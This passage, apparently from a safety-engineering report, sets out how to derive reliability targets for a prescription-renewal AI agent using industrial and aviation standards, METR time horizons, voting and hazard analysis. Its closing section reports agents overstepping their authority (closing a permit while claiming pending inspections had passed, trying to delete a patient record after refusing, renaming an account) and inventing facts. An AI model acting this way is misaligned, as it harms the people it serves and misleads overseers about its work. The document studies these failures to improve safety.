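Papers on AI sometimes misquote these bands. Rabanser and colleagues say SIL 4 requires a probability of dangerous failure below 10⁻⁵, but that figure is the band's lower end, not its upper limit. The standard sets no lower target for a single electronic safety system that is rarely called on to act, because the IEC considered 10⁻⁵ the best that relatively complex systems could achieve. The corresponding limit for continuous operation is one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

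The agent handles about 417 prescription renewals an hour, so its target should be compared with the SIL limits on failures per hour. Using the column for rare demands would be a more serious mistake, because it makes one serious harm in 100,000 renewals look like SIL 4. At that rate, the agent would cause one serious harm every ten days, or 240 hours. Even SIL 1, the weakest level, requires less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. To match that, the agent would have to cause less than one serious harm in about 42 million renewals.

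The comparison is rough. The standard counts failures of a safety function, some of which harm nobody, and its role as a general standard does not extend to medical equipment built to the separate IEC 60601 series. An hourly rate also suits a component that stays broken until someone repairs it, whereas an agent can make one bad decision and get the next one right. A rate per renewal suits the agent better, provided that whoever sets it also works out how many people would be harmed at that rate, given the expected number of renewals.

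### Why aviation gives software no failure rate

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours started as a rough estimate. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, so they wanted systems to cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the probability of every hazard was impractical, so they later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, or one in a billion hours. The limit still applies to each type of catastrophic failure separately.

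The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability of failure. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is, and failures that engineers cannot show to be independent count as a single failure. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, a calculation that puts its probability below one in a billion is not enough.

Engineers do not calculate this kind of probability for software mistakes, because nobody can say how probable an undiscovered mistake is. Records from thousands of pumps show how often one wears out and fails, but conventional flight software does not wear out. A mistake in it causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. The FAA acknowledges that testing every possible state may be impossible for complex systems, so it relies on development assurance, a disciplined process for finding mistakes in requirements, design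 and code. The worse the effects of a malfunction could be, the more rigorous the process has to be.

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has five levels based on how serious the effects of a failure would be. Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, sets 71 objectives for developers. Level D, where the effects would be minor, sets 26, and Level E, where a failure would not affect safety, sets none. At Level A, developers must trace the code to written requirements and show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A Level A rating means that the developers did enough checking for the consequences at stake, not that anyone has measured a failure rate below one in a billion hours.

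This approach works poorly for a language model. Training sets billions of numerical weights, and nobody can identify which ones implement the requirement to check a patient's kidneys. The software around the model is ordinary code, so developers can apply these methods to the part that blocks forbidden orders. For the model itself, they must rely much more on measuring its performance.

### Random and systematic faults

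IEC 61508 similarly distinguishes random from systematic failures in all electronic safety systems. Random failures, such as a relay wearing out, happen at unpredictable times, but engineers can estimate their rate fairly accurately and protect against them with a duplicate part. Systematic failures come from mistakes in the specification, design or software, and a duplicate does little to prevent them because it contains the same mistake.

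The IEC accepts that engineers generally cannot calculate the probability of systematic failures, but it lets developers treat a function as meeting its target once they have satisfied all of the standard's requirements. This convention rests on judgment and industry experience. That experience comes overwhelmingly from conventional equipment and software, so it offers little support for treating a language model the same way.

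The failures of an agent built on a language model have features of both kinds. Its output can vary between identical runs, so some errors look random. But every copy of the agent uses the same weights, so a flaw in them may affect every patient who takes a certain combination of drugs.

The difference matters even if the average error rate is the same. Suppose an agent wrongly approves one renewal in 1,000. If the errors are independent, running the agent twice and requiring both runs to agree would wrongly approve only about one in a million. If the errors all come from one rare combination of drugs that the agent always misjudges, the second run would repeat every error. Real agents probably fall somewhere in between. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so their failure rates can't be multiplied as if the failures were independent.

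Repeated runs can help show which kind of error an agent makes. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, find the share *p* of runs that succeed, and calculate a consistency score, (2*p* − 1)². The score is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is safe, because one that makes the same lethal mistake on every run also scores 1.

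A measured failure rate also applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. Pan and colleagues warn that the evidence may no longer hold after someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool. Unlike a worn relay, which affects one machine, a flawed model update can affect every patient on the same day.

The IEC is revising its standard partly to clarify how it applies to AI. Voting on the IEC's third edition (2026) closed on 13 November 2026, but the edition was still in development. Draft text from BSI, the British standards body, applies the new edition to class I AI, and to class II AI if developers also meet the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. Broadly, existing safety standards are adequate for class I, while class II needs additional methods. An earlier ISO technical report also describes a class III, for which no adequate set of methods is known, and a general-purpose language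 model that chooses its own actions may well belong in that class.

### When stopping also does harm

A target failure rate covers only dangerous failures, not those that leave the system safely stopped. Pan and colleagues even count it as a success when an AI system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a person.

For prescriptions, however, a small share of slow handovers can cause as much harm as the target allows. If the example agent referred 28% of requests, as Doctronic's system did in Utah, it would refer 2,800 a day. If one referral in 10,000 led to serious harm because the patient went without medicine, a patient would be seriously harmed about every three and a half days. That is nearly three times as much harm as the target allows, even if the agent never sent a wrong order.

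Where no safe state exists, designers have to count a loss of service as a dangerous failure and provide another way to keep the service going. An aircraft might have a second flight computer, and a prescription service might have a staffed queue with a deadline. Designers also have to balance the harm from acting wrongly against the harm from not acting, and for prescriptions the right balance depends on the medicine. Missing cholesterol tablets for a few days rarely matters, but suddenly stopping a drug for epilepsy can cause seizures. A single threshold for when the agent should refuse would therefore suit few medicines well.

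Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. HSE, the British workplace regulator, warns in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* that the chance of an undetected dangerous failure grows over time. A drug-interaction check whose database had stopped updating might look normal until someone tested it with a newly listed combination. If such a check breaks once in ten years on average and staff test it once a year, a break goes unnoticed for about six months, so the check is broken about 5% of the time. Monthly tests would reduce that to about 0.4%.

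### An absolute limit or a human standard

The example's target of one serious harm in 100,000 is absolute, because it doesn't depend on how well clinicians perform. The alternative is to require an agent to be at least as safe as a competent person. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

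The case for a human standard is that a person will make the decision if the agent does not, and people make mistakes too. Suppose clinicians caused serious harm in one of every 20,000 renewals and an agent did so in one of every 40,000. The agent would miss the absolute target, but at 10,000 renewals a day, using it would prevent one serious harm every four days. An absolute target can also be too lenient. If clinicians caused serious harm in one of every 500,000 renewals, an agent that exactly met the target would cause serious harm five times as often as the clinicians it replaced.

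However, a human standard requires measuring how often people fail, which is difficult. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on flight crew errors, and instead asks specialists to judge whether a crew could reasonably be expected to notice a problem and deal with it in time. An absolute limit does not need a human baseline. It can also reflect the view that people are entitled to more protection from risks that others impose on them.

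It is also unclear which human an agent should be compared with. Utah officials had in mind clinicians who give each refill request little review, while the American College of Physicians had in mind a doctor who would notice a patient getting worse. Both the agent and the clinicians also have to be judged on the same cases. If an agent refers the hardest 28% of requests, a fair comparison would use clinicians' performance on the remaining 72%, where they probably make fewer mistakes than usual.

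Agreement rates like those in Utah's trials cannot replace this comparison, because they do not measure harm. They are also far too coarse, since even Legion Health's 99% pass mark allows disagreement in 1% of cases, a thousand times the example's target rate for serious harm.

The two approaches overlap, since aviation's absolute limit came from an estimate of how often aircraft were already crashing. For prescription renewals, a human standard seems the better test of whether to use an agent, because patients who don't get the agent still depend on the existing service. But comparing averages misses the fact that every copy of an agent has the same weaknesses, while clinicians' weaknesses vary, so the service also needs an absolute limit on how many patients one fault can reach before someone finds it. A fault that affected one renewal in 1,000 would reach ten patients a day, or 70 between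 weekly checks.

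## Calculating how errors build up over many steps

The example's target of one seriously harmful renewal in 100,000 applies to a whole run, but an agent can make a mistake at any step. Whoever sets the target therefore has to work out how accurate each step must be. A simple formula gives a first estimate, and data from real agents show where that formula is inaccurate.

### The simplest model

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, an error at one step has no effect on the chance of an error at the next, and nothing corrects an error. A run then succeeds only if every step does. The chance of getting two steps right is *p* × *p*, and for *n* steps it is *p*ⁿ.

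The formula can also be solved for the longest run that succeeds with probability *s*. Setting *p*ⁿ equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives *n* = ln *s* / ln *p*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to argue that small gains in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. For example, raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest feasible run about ten times longer.

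| Accuracy per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Longest run with at least 50% success | Longest run with at least 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 81.8% | 36.6% | 68 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 98.0% | 90.5% | 692 steps | 10 steps |

At the assumed 10,000 renewals a day and 20 steps per renewal, an agent with 99% accuracy per step would get about 1,820 renewals wrong each day. With 99.9% accuracy per step, it would get about 200 wrong.

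The target, however, concerns only errors that lead to serious harm. Let *q* be the chance of such an error at each step. If nothing catches these errors, the chance that a 20-step run contains at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 1 in 100,000 gives a *q* of about 5 in 10 million, or one dangerous error in 2 million steps. When errors are this rare, dividing the target by the number of steps gives almost exactly the same answer.

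The step error rate, which counts every error that would spoil the run, can be higher than this. If one spoiled run in 100 caused serious harm, the agent could make 5 errors in 100,000 steps, an accuracy of 99.995%. If only one in 1,000 did, 99.95% would be enough. To tell whether an agent meets the target, we therefore need to know both its accuracy and what share of its errors is dangerous.

Counting steps is also an imperfect way to measure the length of a task. An agent that opens three test results with one tool call takes fewer steps than one that makes three calls, but it has to read just as much and has as many chances to misread something. Steps also differ in difficulty, and some parts of a run are much more likely than others to introduce a dangerous error. For these reasons, much of the research on long tasks measures their length by how long a person takes to do them.

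### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks several times and fits a curve relating the agent's success to how long people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80% success.

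The curve that METR fits can be written as

success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, whatever β is.

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore made the tasks about ten times shorter. In May, METR added an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay critical of such charts, gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as four hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model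 capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities had also become harder to measure.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours. People often misread it as the time the agent works, or as evidence that the agent can do everything a professional does in 12 hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and an experienced employee might need much less time. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between fields of work, and none of its tasks involves a patient.

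The figures are also imprecise. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. A reliable estimate needs some tasks that the agent fails, but only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more. When METR left out the tasks whose content is public, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over seven. The human completion times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. A separate reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that a systematic error in these times as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double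 changed much less, by under 10%.

A safety engineer would want a horizon at 99% or higher. METR does not publish one, because it would need many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR's formula can still produce a 99% horizon, but the result depends heavily on a few failures at easy tasks. With the 50% and 80% figures for Opus 4.6, the formula gives about 19 seconds. In one of its checks, METR changed the data so that the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This allowed a steeper curve, which lowered the 50% horizon to nine hours and raised the 80% horizon to just over two hours. The formula then gives a 99% horizon of nearly four minutes, about 12 times as long as before.

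Those failures matter most for prescriptions. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. By the same reasoning, 10,000 renewals a day are 10,000 short tasks. An agent's ability to finish half of all 12-hour programming projects is therefore weak evidence of how often it would make a dangerous mistake in a few minutes' work on one patient's record.

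### Results from real work

Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. Most work is less tidy, and people may disagree about whether a job was done well. The agents used by OpenAI's research staff face messier assignments than benchmarks do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The 50% horizon at OpenAI in October was therefore probably below three or four hours, even though the agents used newer models than Opus 4.6.

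At 80% success, the difference is larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates a horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data and about nine minutes from Google's, compared with METR's four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for tool faults.

Part of this gap may come from how people measure time. The same essay notes that an expert might finish some of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR hired. Dividing four hours by ten gives 24 minutes, which is not far from 16. But the essay also compares the company data with estimates for newer models, extrapolated from their general test scores. Those estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, so a tenfold correction would still leave them more than three times as high as the company data.

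Task length explains only some of the agent failures at OpenAI. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. A hospital that knew only an agent's average horizon could easily assign it a kind of task it often fails.

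### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

The *p*ⁿ model assumes that every step is equally risky. When task length is measured in time rather than steps, the equivalent assumption is a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed is as likely to fail in the next minute as it was in the first. The probability of success then halves with each additional *h* of task length, where *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, so the agent succeeds at a task of length *t* with probability 0.5^(*t*/*h*).

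The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a constant hazard as a starting assumption for AI agents in 2025, because it was simple and fitted METR's data reasonably well. He gave it up in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to the same data. This changes the formula to 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*). The shape parameter *k* is 1 if the hazard is constant, above 1 if it rises with time, as in a machine that wears out, and below 1 if it falls. Hamilton's estimates clustered around 0.6, and Ord was persuaded because they were below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, since adding a parameter to a curve never makes its best fit worse.

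For the same 50% horizon, a falling hazard means a higher chance of success on long tasks but a lower one on short tasks, because an agent with a lower *k* fails more often at the start. The table compares the two assumptions for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR's tasks can reliably measure.

| Required success rate | Longest task if the hazard is constant | Longest task if *k* is 0.6 |
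|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and the two are nearly the same in the middle of the range. At 99%, however, Ord reports that the log-logistic horizon is 20 times longer, which would turn the 50 seconds in the table into about 17 minutes. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seemed more plausible before anyone looked at the data, but he concludes that nobody knows which curve is right and that horizons at 99% are deeply uncertain.

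Both curves are doubtful for very short tasks. Hamilton's fit for people has a shape of about 0.37, so a person with a 16-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of less than a second. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail even trivial tasks about once in every 100 or 200 attempts. If there is such a minimum error rate, some levels of reliability can't be reached however short the task is, and a smooth curve doesn't capture this limit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the models, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Extrapolating from hours to seconds means crossing that flat stretch, which neither curve allows for.

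OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of whether the hazard is constant. If the tasks in its two groups took three and six hours on average, a constant hazard would make the success rate on the longer tasks the square of the rate on the shorter ones. A 46% success rate at three hours would then imply 21% at six, but the actual figure was 35%. In March, the 23% success rate on the shorter tasks would have implied about 5% on the longer ones, but the actual figure was 13%. In both months, the hazard seems to fall as a task goes on, though the longer tasks may also have been of an easier kind.

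The falling hazard does not show that an agent becomes more careful as it works, because the curves compare tasks of different lengths, not the beginning and end of the same run. A mixture of easy and hard tasks alone can produce a falling hazard, because the agent quickly fails the hard ones and those that remain are mostly easy. METR has evidence of such a mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success on most of those tasks was far from 50%.

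The same could happen with patients. Assume that a prescription agent makes an error at 1% of its steps on average. If the errors are spread evenly, about 18% of 20-step runs contain at least one. If instead all the errors occur in the 10% of cases with the most complicated records, the agent gets 10% of the steps in those cases wrong, and only about 9% of all runs contain an error. But for a patient with a complicated record, the chance that the run contains an error is 88%. Because *p*ⁿ uses the average, it overstates the total number of runs that contain an error and badly understates the risk to these patients.

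### When one error leads to another

Steps can also depend on each other within a run. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task simple enough to rule out poor planning as the cause of failure. They gave each model a dictionary pairing words with numbers. At each turn they named some words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the conversation grew longer, even in models that were almost perfect at the first turn.

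To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier part of the conversation to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at a later turn. The more mistakes the model's earlier answers contained, the more new ones it made, an effect they call self-conditioning. A likely explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, and a text full of mistakes usually continues with more of them. Larger models were no less prone to the effect. Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it, so it may be a smaller problem for most current agents than for the models in the experiment that lacked this training.

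If a single uncorrected error spoils a run, self-conditioning lowers the success rate only by making recovery less likely. An agent that misreads a kidney test at step 5 might notice the contradiction at step 12, but it is less likely to do so if the earlier mistake has made it more error-prone. The later errors also make the average step error rate a misleading guide to how often runs fail. Suppose one 20-step run in ten goes wrong halfway through and contains ten errors, while the other nine contain none. The average step error rate is 5%, and *p*ⁿ would predict that 64% of runs fail, when only 10% do.

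This pattern is clear in longer runs, such as those in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), where models managed a simulated vending machine for months of simulated time, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. The best model in the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned $500 into about $2,200 on average, but its worst run ended with less money than it had started with. In that run the model acted as if a delivery had arrived when it had not, decided to close the business, and then tried to report the daily fee to the FBI. Other models also had runs that derailed, and they rarely recovered. The derailments did not coincide with the model's working memory filling up. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the frequency of such runs in 2025 is a poor guide to today's agents. The study still matters because hardly any of its runs resembled the average.

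Derailment is easy to detect. If the example agent normally takes 20 steps and a run has reached step 60, something has probably gone wrong, and the harness can end the run and pass the request to a clinician. A step limit like this would have stopped the agent that spent 81 turns waiting for a colleague it had never contacted. It would not catch a run that takes the usual 20 steps and looks normal but ends in the wrong dose.

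### Checking and retrying

The *p*ⁿ model underestimates reliability because it leaves out error correction. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, a check catches 90% of those errors, and the agent repeats any step that fails the check until it passes. About 0.1% of steps then end in an undetected error. Over 20 steps, the share of error-free runs rises from 82% to 98%, the same improvement as cutting the agent's own error rate to 0.1%.

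Retrying a whole run can also help. If a run succeeds 82% of the time and failures are always obvious, three independent attempts will produce at least one success 99.4% of the time. Programmers routinely rely on this because they can test code automatically and discard it if it fails.

A prescription agent has no such test. The first sign that a renewal was wrong may be a bleed three weeks later. The agent can safely reread a record, but it can't safely repeat an order that the pharmacy has already filled. Many failures may also recur when the agent tries again. GPT-5, for example, failed some METR tasks on every attempt.

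Letting an agent retry after a rejection can make a service less safe. Suppose the agent always judges a particular request wrongly, and a check misses 5% of wrong orders at random. With a single attempt, a wrong order gets through 5% of the time. If the agent can revise and resubmit the order for up to five attempts in total, a wrong order gets through 23% of the time. A rejected order should therefore usually go to a person, and a system that allows retries should limit and record them.

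### Voting and the million-step puzzle

In voting, several copies of a model answer the same question and the system accepts the answer that most of them give, so nobody has to recognise the right answer. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority answer from three copies is wrong about three times in 10,000.

Meyerson and colleagues (2025) extended this to a much longer task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, language models had gone wrong after a few hundred moves at most.

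The system split the puzzle into single moves and sent a small model a new request for each one. The request contained only the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next, so no earlier mistakes or long history could affect the model's answer. The system discarded any answer that was unusually long or in the wrong format, because such answers were more often wrong. It repeated the request until it had received one move three more times than any other, and then made that move. It completed the puzzle without an error.

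The arithmetic shows why such a small lead is enough. Assume that each answer is wrong 0.2% of the time, that the errors are independent, and that all the wrong votes go to the same rival move. The chance that the wrong move gets three votes ahead first is

(1 − *p*)³ / (*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³)

which is about 8 in a billion when *p* is 0.998. Over a million moves, the chance of even one mistake is under 1%. Without voting, the same model would make about 2,100 mistakes. On paper, voting would also solve the prescription problem. Eight errors in a billion steps is about 60 times better than the example's limit of 5 in 10 million, even if every error were dangerous.

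The puzzle, however, met conditions that safety-critical work rarely does. Each request contained all the information the model needed. If a patient's record lacks a recent kidney test, every copy of the model reads the same incomplete record, and even a unanimous vote can't make up for the missing result. The puzzle also has exactly one correct next move, which makes votes easy to count. There may be no agreed answer to whether a patient's tiredness is a side effect, and ten copies may word their replies in ten ways. Meyerson and colleagues also knew in advance how to divide the task into steps, while a prescription agent has to decide what to look at next based on what it has just found.

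Voting also requires the right answer to be the most common one at every step, not just on average. If a model misjudges a rare combination of drugs 60% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead raises the error rate for patients who take that combination from 60% to 77%, and requiring a larger lead raises it further.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because agents built on the same model often fail together, as in the experiments that Pan and colleagues cite. Even a small share of common-cause failures, in which one flaw defeats every copy at once, cancels most of the benefit of voting. Assume again that each answer is wrong 0.2% of the time, but that one error in 100 is shared by every copy. Voting removes nearly all the errors except the shared ones, which leaves 2 errors in 100,000 steps, or 40 in every 100,000 renewals of 20 steps. If all of them were dangerous, the agent's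 rate of dangerous errors would be 40 times the example's target, and adding more voters would not reduce it.

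## Finding the ways an agent can fail

Voting between copies of an agent cannot remove an error that every copy shares, so someone has to look for such errors before they affect a patient. Engineers have three established methods for this. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the failure of a single part and traces its effects, while fault tree analysis starts with one specific harm and traces its possible causes. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also starts with a harm, but examines how the commands that control the system could lead to it. All three were designed for other kinds of machine, and each can miss failures that agents are prone to. Records of failed runs help engineers find some of the failures these methods miss.

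### FMEA: from the part to the harm

In an FMEA, a team lists the parts of a system and the ways each part can fail, called failure modes. For each mode, the team records the cause, the effect on the whole system and how anyone would notice it. It then ranks the modes, usually by how severe, how frequent and how hard to detect they are, and chooses safeguards for the highest-ranked ones.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of two amplifiers working in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If any failure stopped the system, the system would fail about 2 times in 1,000. But 90% of failures break the circuit in a way that leaves the other amplifier working. Only the remaining 10% stop the system, so the estimate falls to 2 in 10,000.

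Pan and colleagues have adapted the method to AI. Their list of "parts" includes data, models, tools, attackers and the organisation's own procedures. A tool might fail by changing the format of its replies, for instance, or a hospital might have no clear rule about who takes over a referred case. They match each failure mode with signals that staff could observe.

An FMEA considers one fault at a time, so it misses failures caused by combinations of faults. Stamatelatos and colleagues also warn that it can turn into form-filling. A bigger problem with agents is that many failures involve more than one part. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) found that failures often arise where a model's output meets ordinary program code, and rarely stay within one component. In the earlier example of the misread kidney-test date, the laboratory could have followed its manual and the agent could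 have read the date as many people would, so each part might have passed its own test.

An amplifier can also fail in only a limited number of ways, while a language model can produce almost any text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, note that language models are prone to fabricating answers, losing track of long tasks and reacting to small changes in wording. A team that listed only the mistakes human pharmacists make would miss some of these failures.

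### Fault trees: back from the harm

A fault tree starts with one specific harm, called the top event. The analyst asks what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, and continues down to basic events that need no further explanation. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes of which any one is enough. The analyst then uses the finished tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the harm. A cut set with only one event is a weak point, because that event is enough to cause the harm.

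For the renewal agent, the top event might be that a patient with failing kidneys receives the usual dose. For this to happen, the agent must approve the order, and an interlock, a safeguard that automatically blocks forbidden actions, must let it through. The agent might approve the order because it misread the date of the kidney test or because the record contains no recent test. The interlock might let the order through because its software has broken down or because the same test is missing. The missing test appears on both sides of the AND gate, so it is a cut set by itself.

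The effect can be large. In the earlier illustration, the agent missed one dangerous request in 250 and the automatic check missed one in ten of those, so together they missed one in 2,500, the most the target allowed. If the test is missing in one dangerous request in 500, and both the agent and the check let those orders through, the total rises to about six in 2,500. A more accurate model would do little to lower this figure, but an interlock that blocked every order without a recent test would bring it back to about one in 2,500.

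Fault trees contain only the faults that the analyst considers realistic. Few analysts would have included an agent renaming its own account after a colleague, as the one in the simulated software company did. The analyst also has to cut any feedback loops to draw the tree, but an agent works in a loop, and its later decisions depend on the results of earlier ones. The tree shows how to combine probabilities, but the analyst has to estimate them, and there are few records of agents' past decisions to use.

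### STPA: unsafe commands

A system can cause harm even when every part works as specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the NASA spacecraft landed. Sensors in the legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about this behaviour, but the software requirements didn't mention it. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

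STPA looks for such cases in four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as a patient's death, and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back.
3. Ask in what circumstances each command would be unsafe.
4. Work out why that might happen, including cases where someone gives a safe command and nobody carries it out.

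The third step uses a fixed list of four possibilities, shown here for the renewal agent.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not refer a doubtful request, and the patient runs out of epilepsy medicine |
| Wrongly given | The agent orders the usual dose although the patient's kidneys have deteriorated |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent sends the order before the patient has answered its question about side effects |
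| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Automatic refills continue after a hospital has stopped the medicine |

The last possibility applies only to actions that continue over time. A single order is complete once the agent sends it, but a standing permission to refill can outlast the reason for it. In the fourth step, analysts would ask why the refills continued. Perhaps the hospital's decision never reached the agent, or the agent cancelled the refills but the pharmacy's system did not act on the message.

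Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods found, plus many further causes, at lower cost. Leveson devised the method, so these judgments are not neutral. But STPA suits agents well because it covers interactions. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. In the paper's example, the user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the colleagues why, even though its tools for reading the calendar, changing events and sending email all work correctly. The analysis starts from what each person affected values, in this case privacy, and ends with a rule that software outside the agent can enforce: an email must not contain event details that are private to someone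 other than the recipient. Doshi and colleagues checked such rules in a mathematical model, not in a working product.

STPA requires a list of commands, which is easy to write for an engine controller but hard for an agent that can run any code. The list should cover everything the agent's tools permit, not just what its task requires. Nobody analysing the task of asking a colleague for a file would list "rename a user account", but someone listing what an administrator's login permits might. STPA also gives no probabilities, so it cannot show whether an agent meets its target.

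Teams can use language-model tools to help with these analyses, but the tools can fail too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to one such tool and found hazards including unlogged model calls and a report issued with unresolved validation errors.

For the renewal agent, STPA seems the best starting point because so much depends on the information the agent has when it sends an order. A fault tree can then reveal causes that defeat several safeguards at once, and an FMEA table is convenient for recording the results.

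### How agents have failed

A team doing any of these analyses needs to know what agents do wrong. Most documented failures come from simulations and benchmarks, where researchers can read the full record of each run.

**Invented facts.** An agent that lacks a fact may make one up and treat it as true in later steps. In runs that Wang and colleagues examined, some agents gave a tool a placeholder, such as a dummy access key for a map service, and the tool reported success. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, describes a study in which users left out information that a tool needed. The models tended to fill in a plausible value instead of asking for the missing information.

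Agents can **misread observations**, as the vending-machine agent did when it treated an expected delivery as one that had arrived. They can also ignore a result they already have. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes agents asked to calculate an average profit from a file. One got the right answer within a few turns, then repeated the calculation until it ran out of turns.

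**Actions beyond the agent's authority.** *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that was allowed to review building permits but not to finalise one while a requirement was outstanding. The agent opened records showing that the fire-safety inspection was still pending. After a simulated user urged it to keep things moving, it wrote a summary saying that nothing stood in the way, then closed the permit, stating that all inspections had passed. Across 12 agents and 1,072 scenarios, language-model judges rated 47% of runs unsafe. This is not the rate to expect in ordinary work, because the simulated users applied pressure on purpose and some of the models were old.

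**Lost constraints.** An agent may state a rule and then break it. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, a user asked for a patient's record to be deleted "just for fun". One agent refused, calling the request unethical and illegal, but then read the database repeatedly and tried to run code that would remove the record. The experiments used only four tasks and seven models, and the models are now old. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes a simpler way to lose a rule. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and an early instruction can fall outside that limit without triggering an error message.

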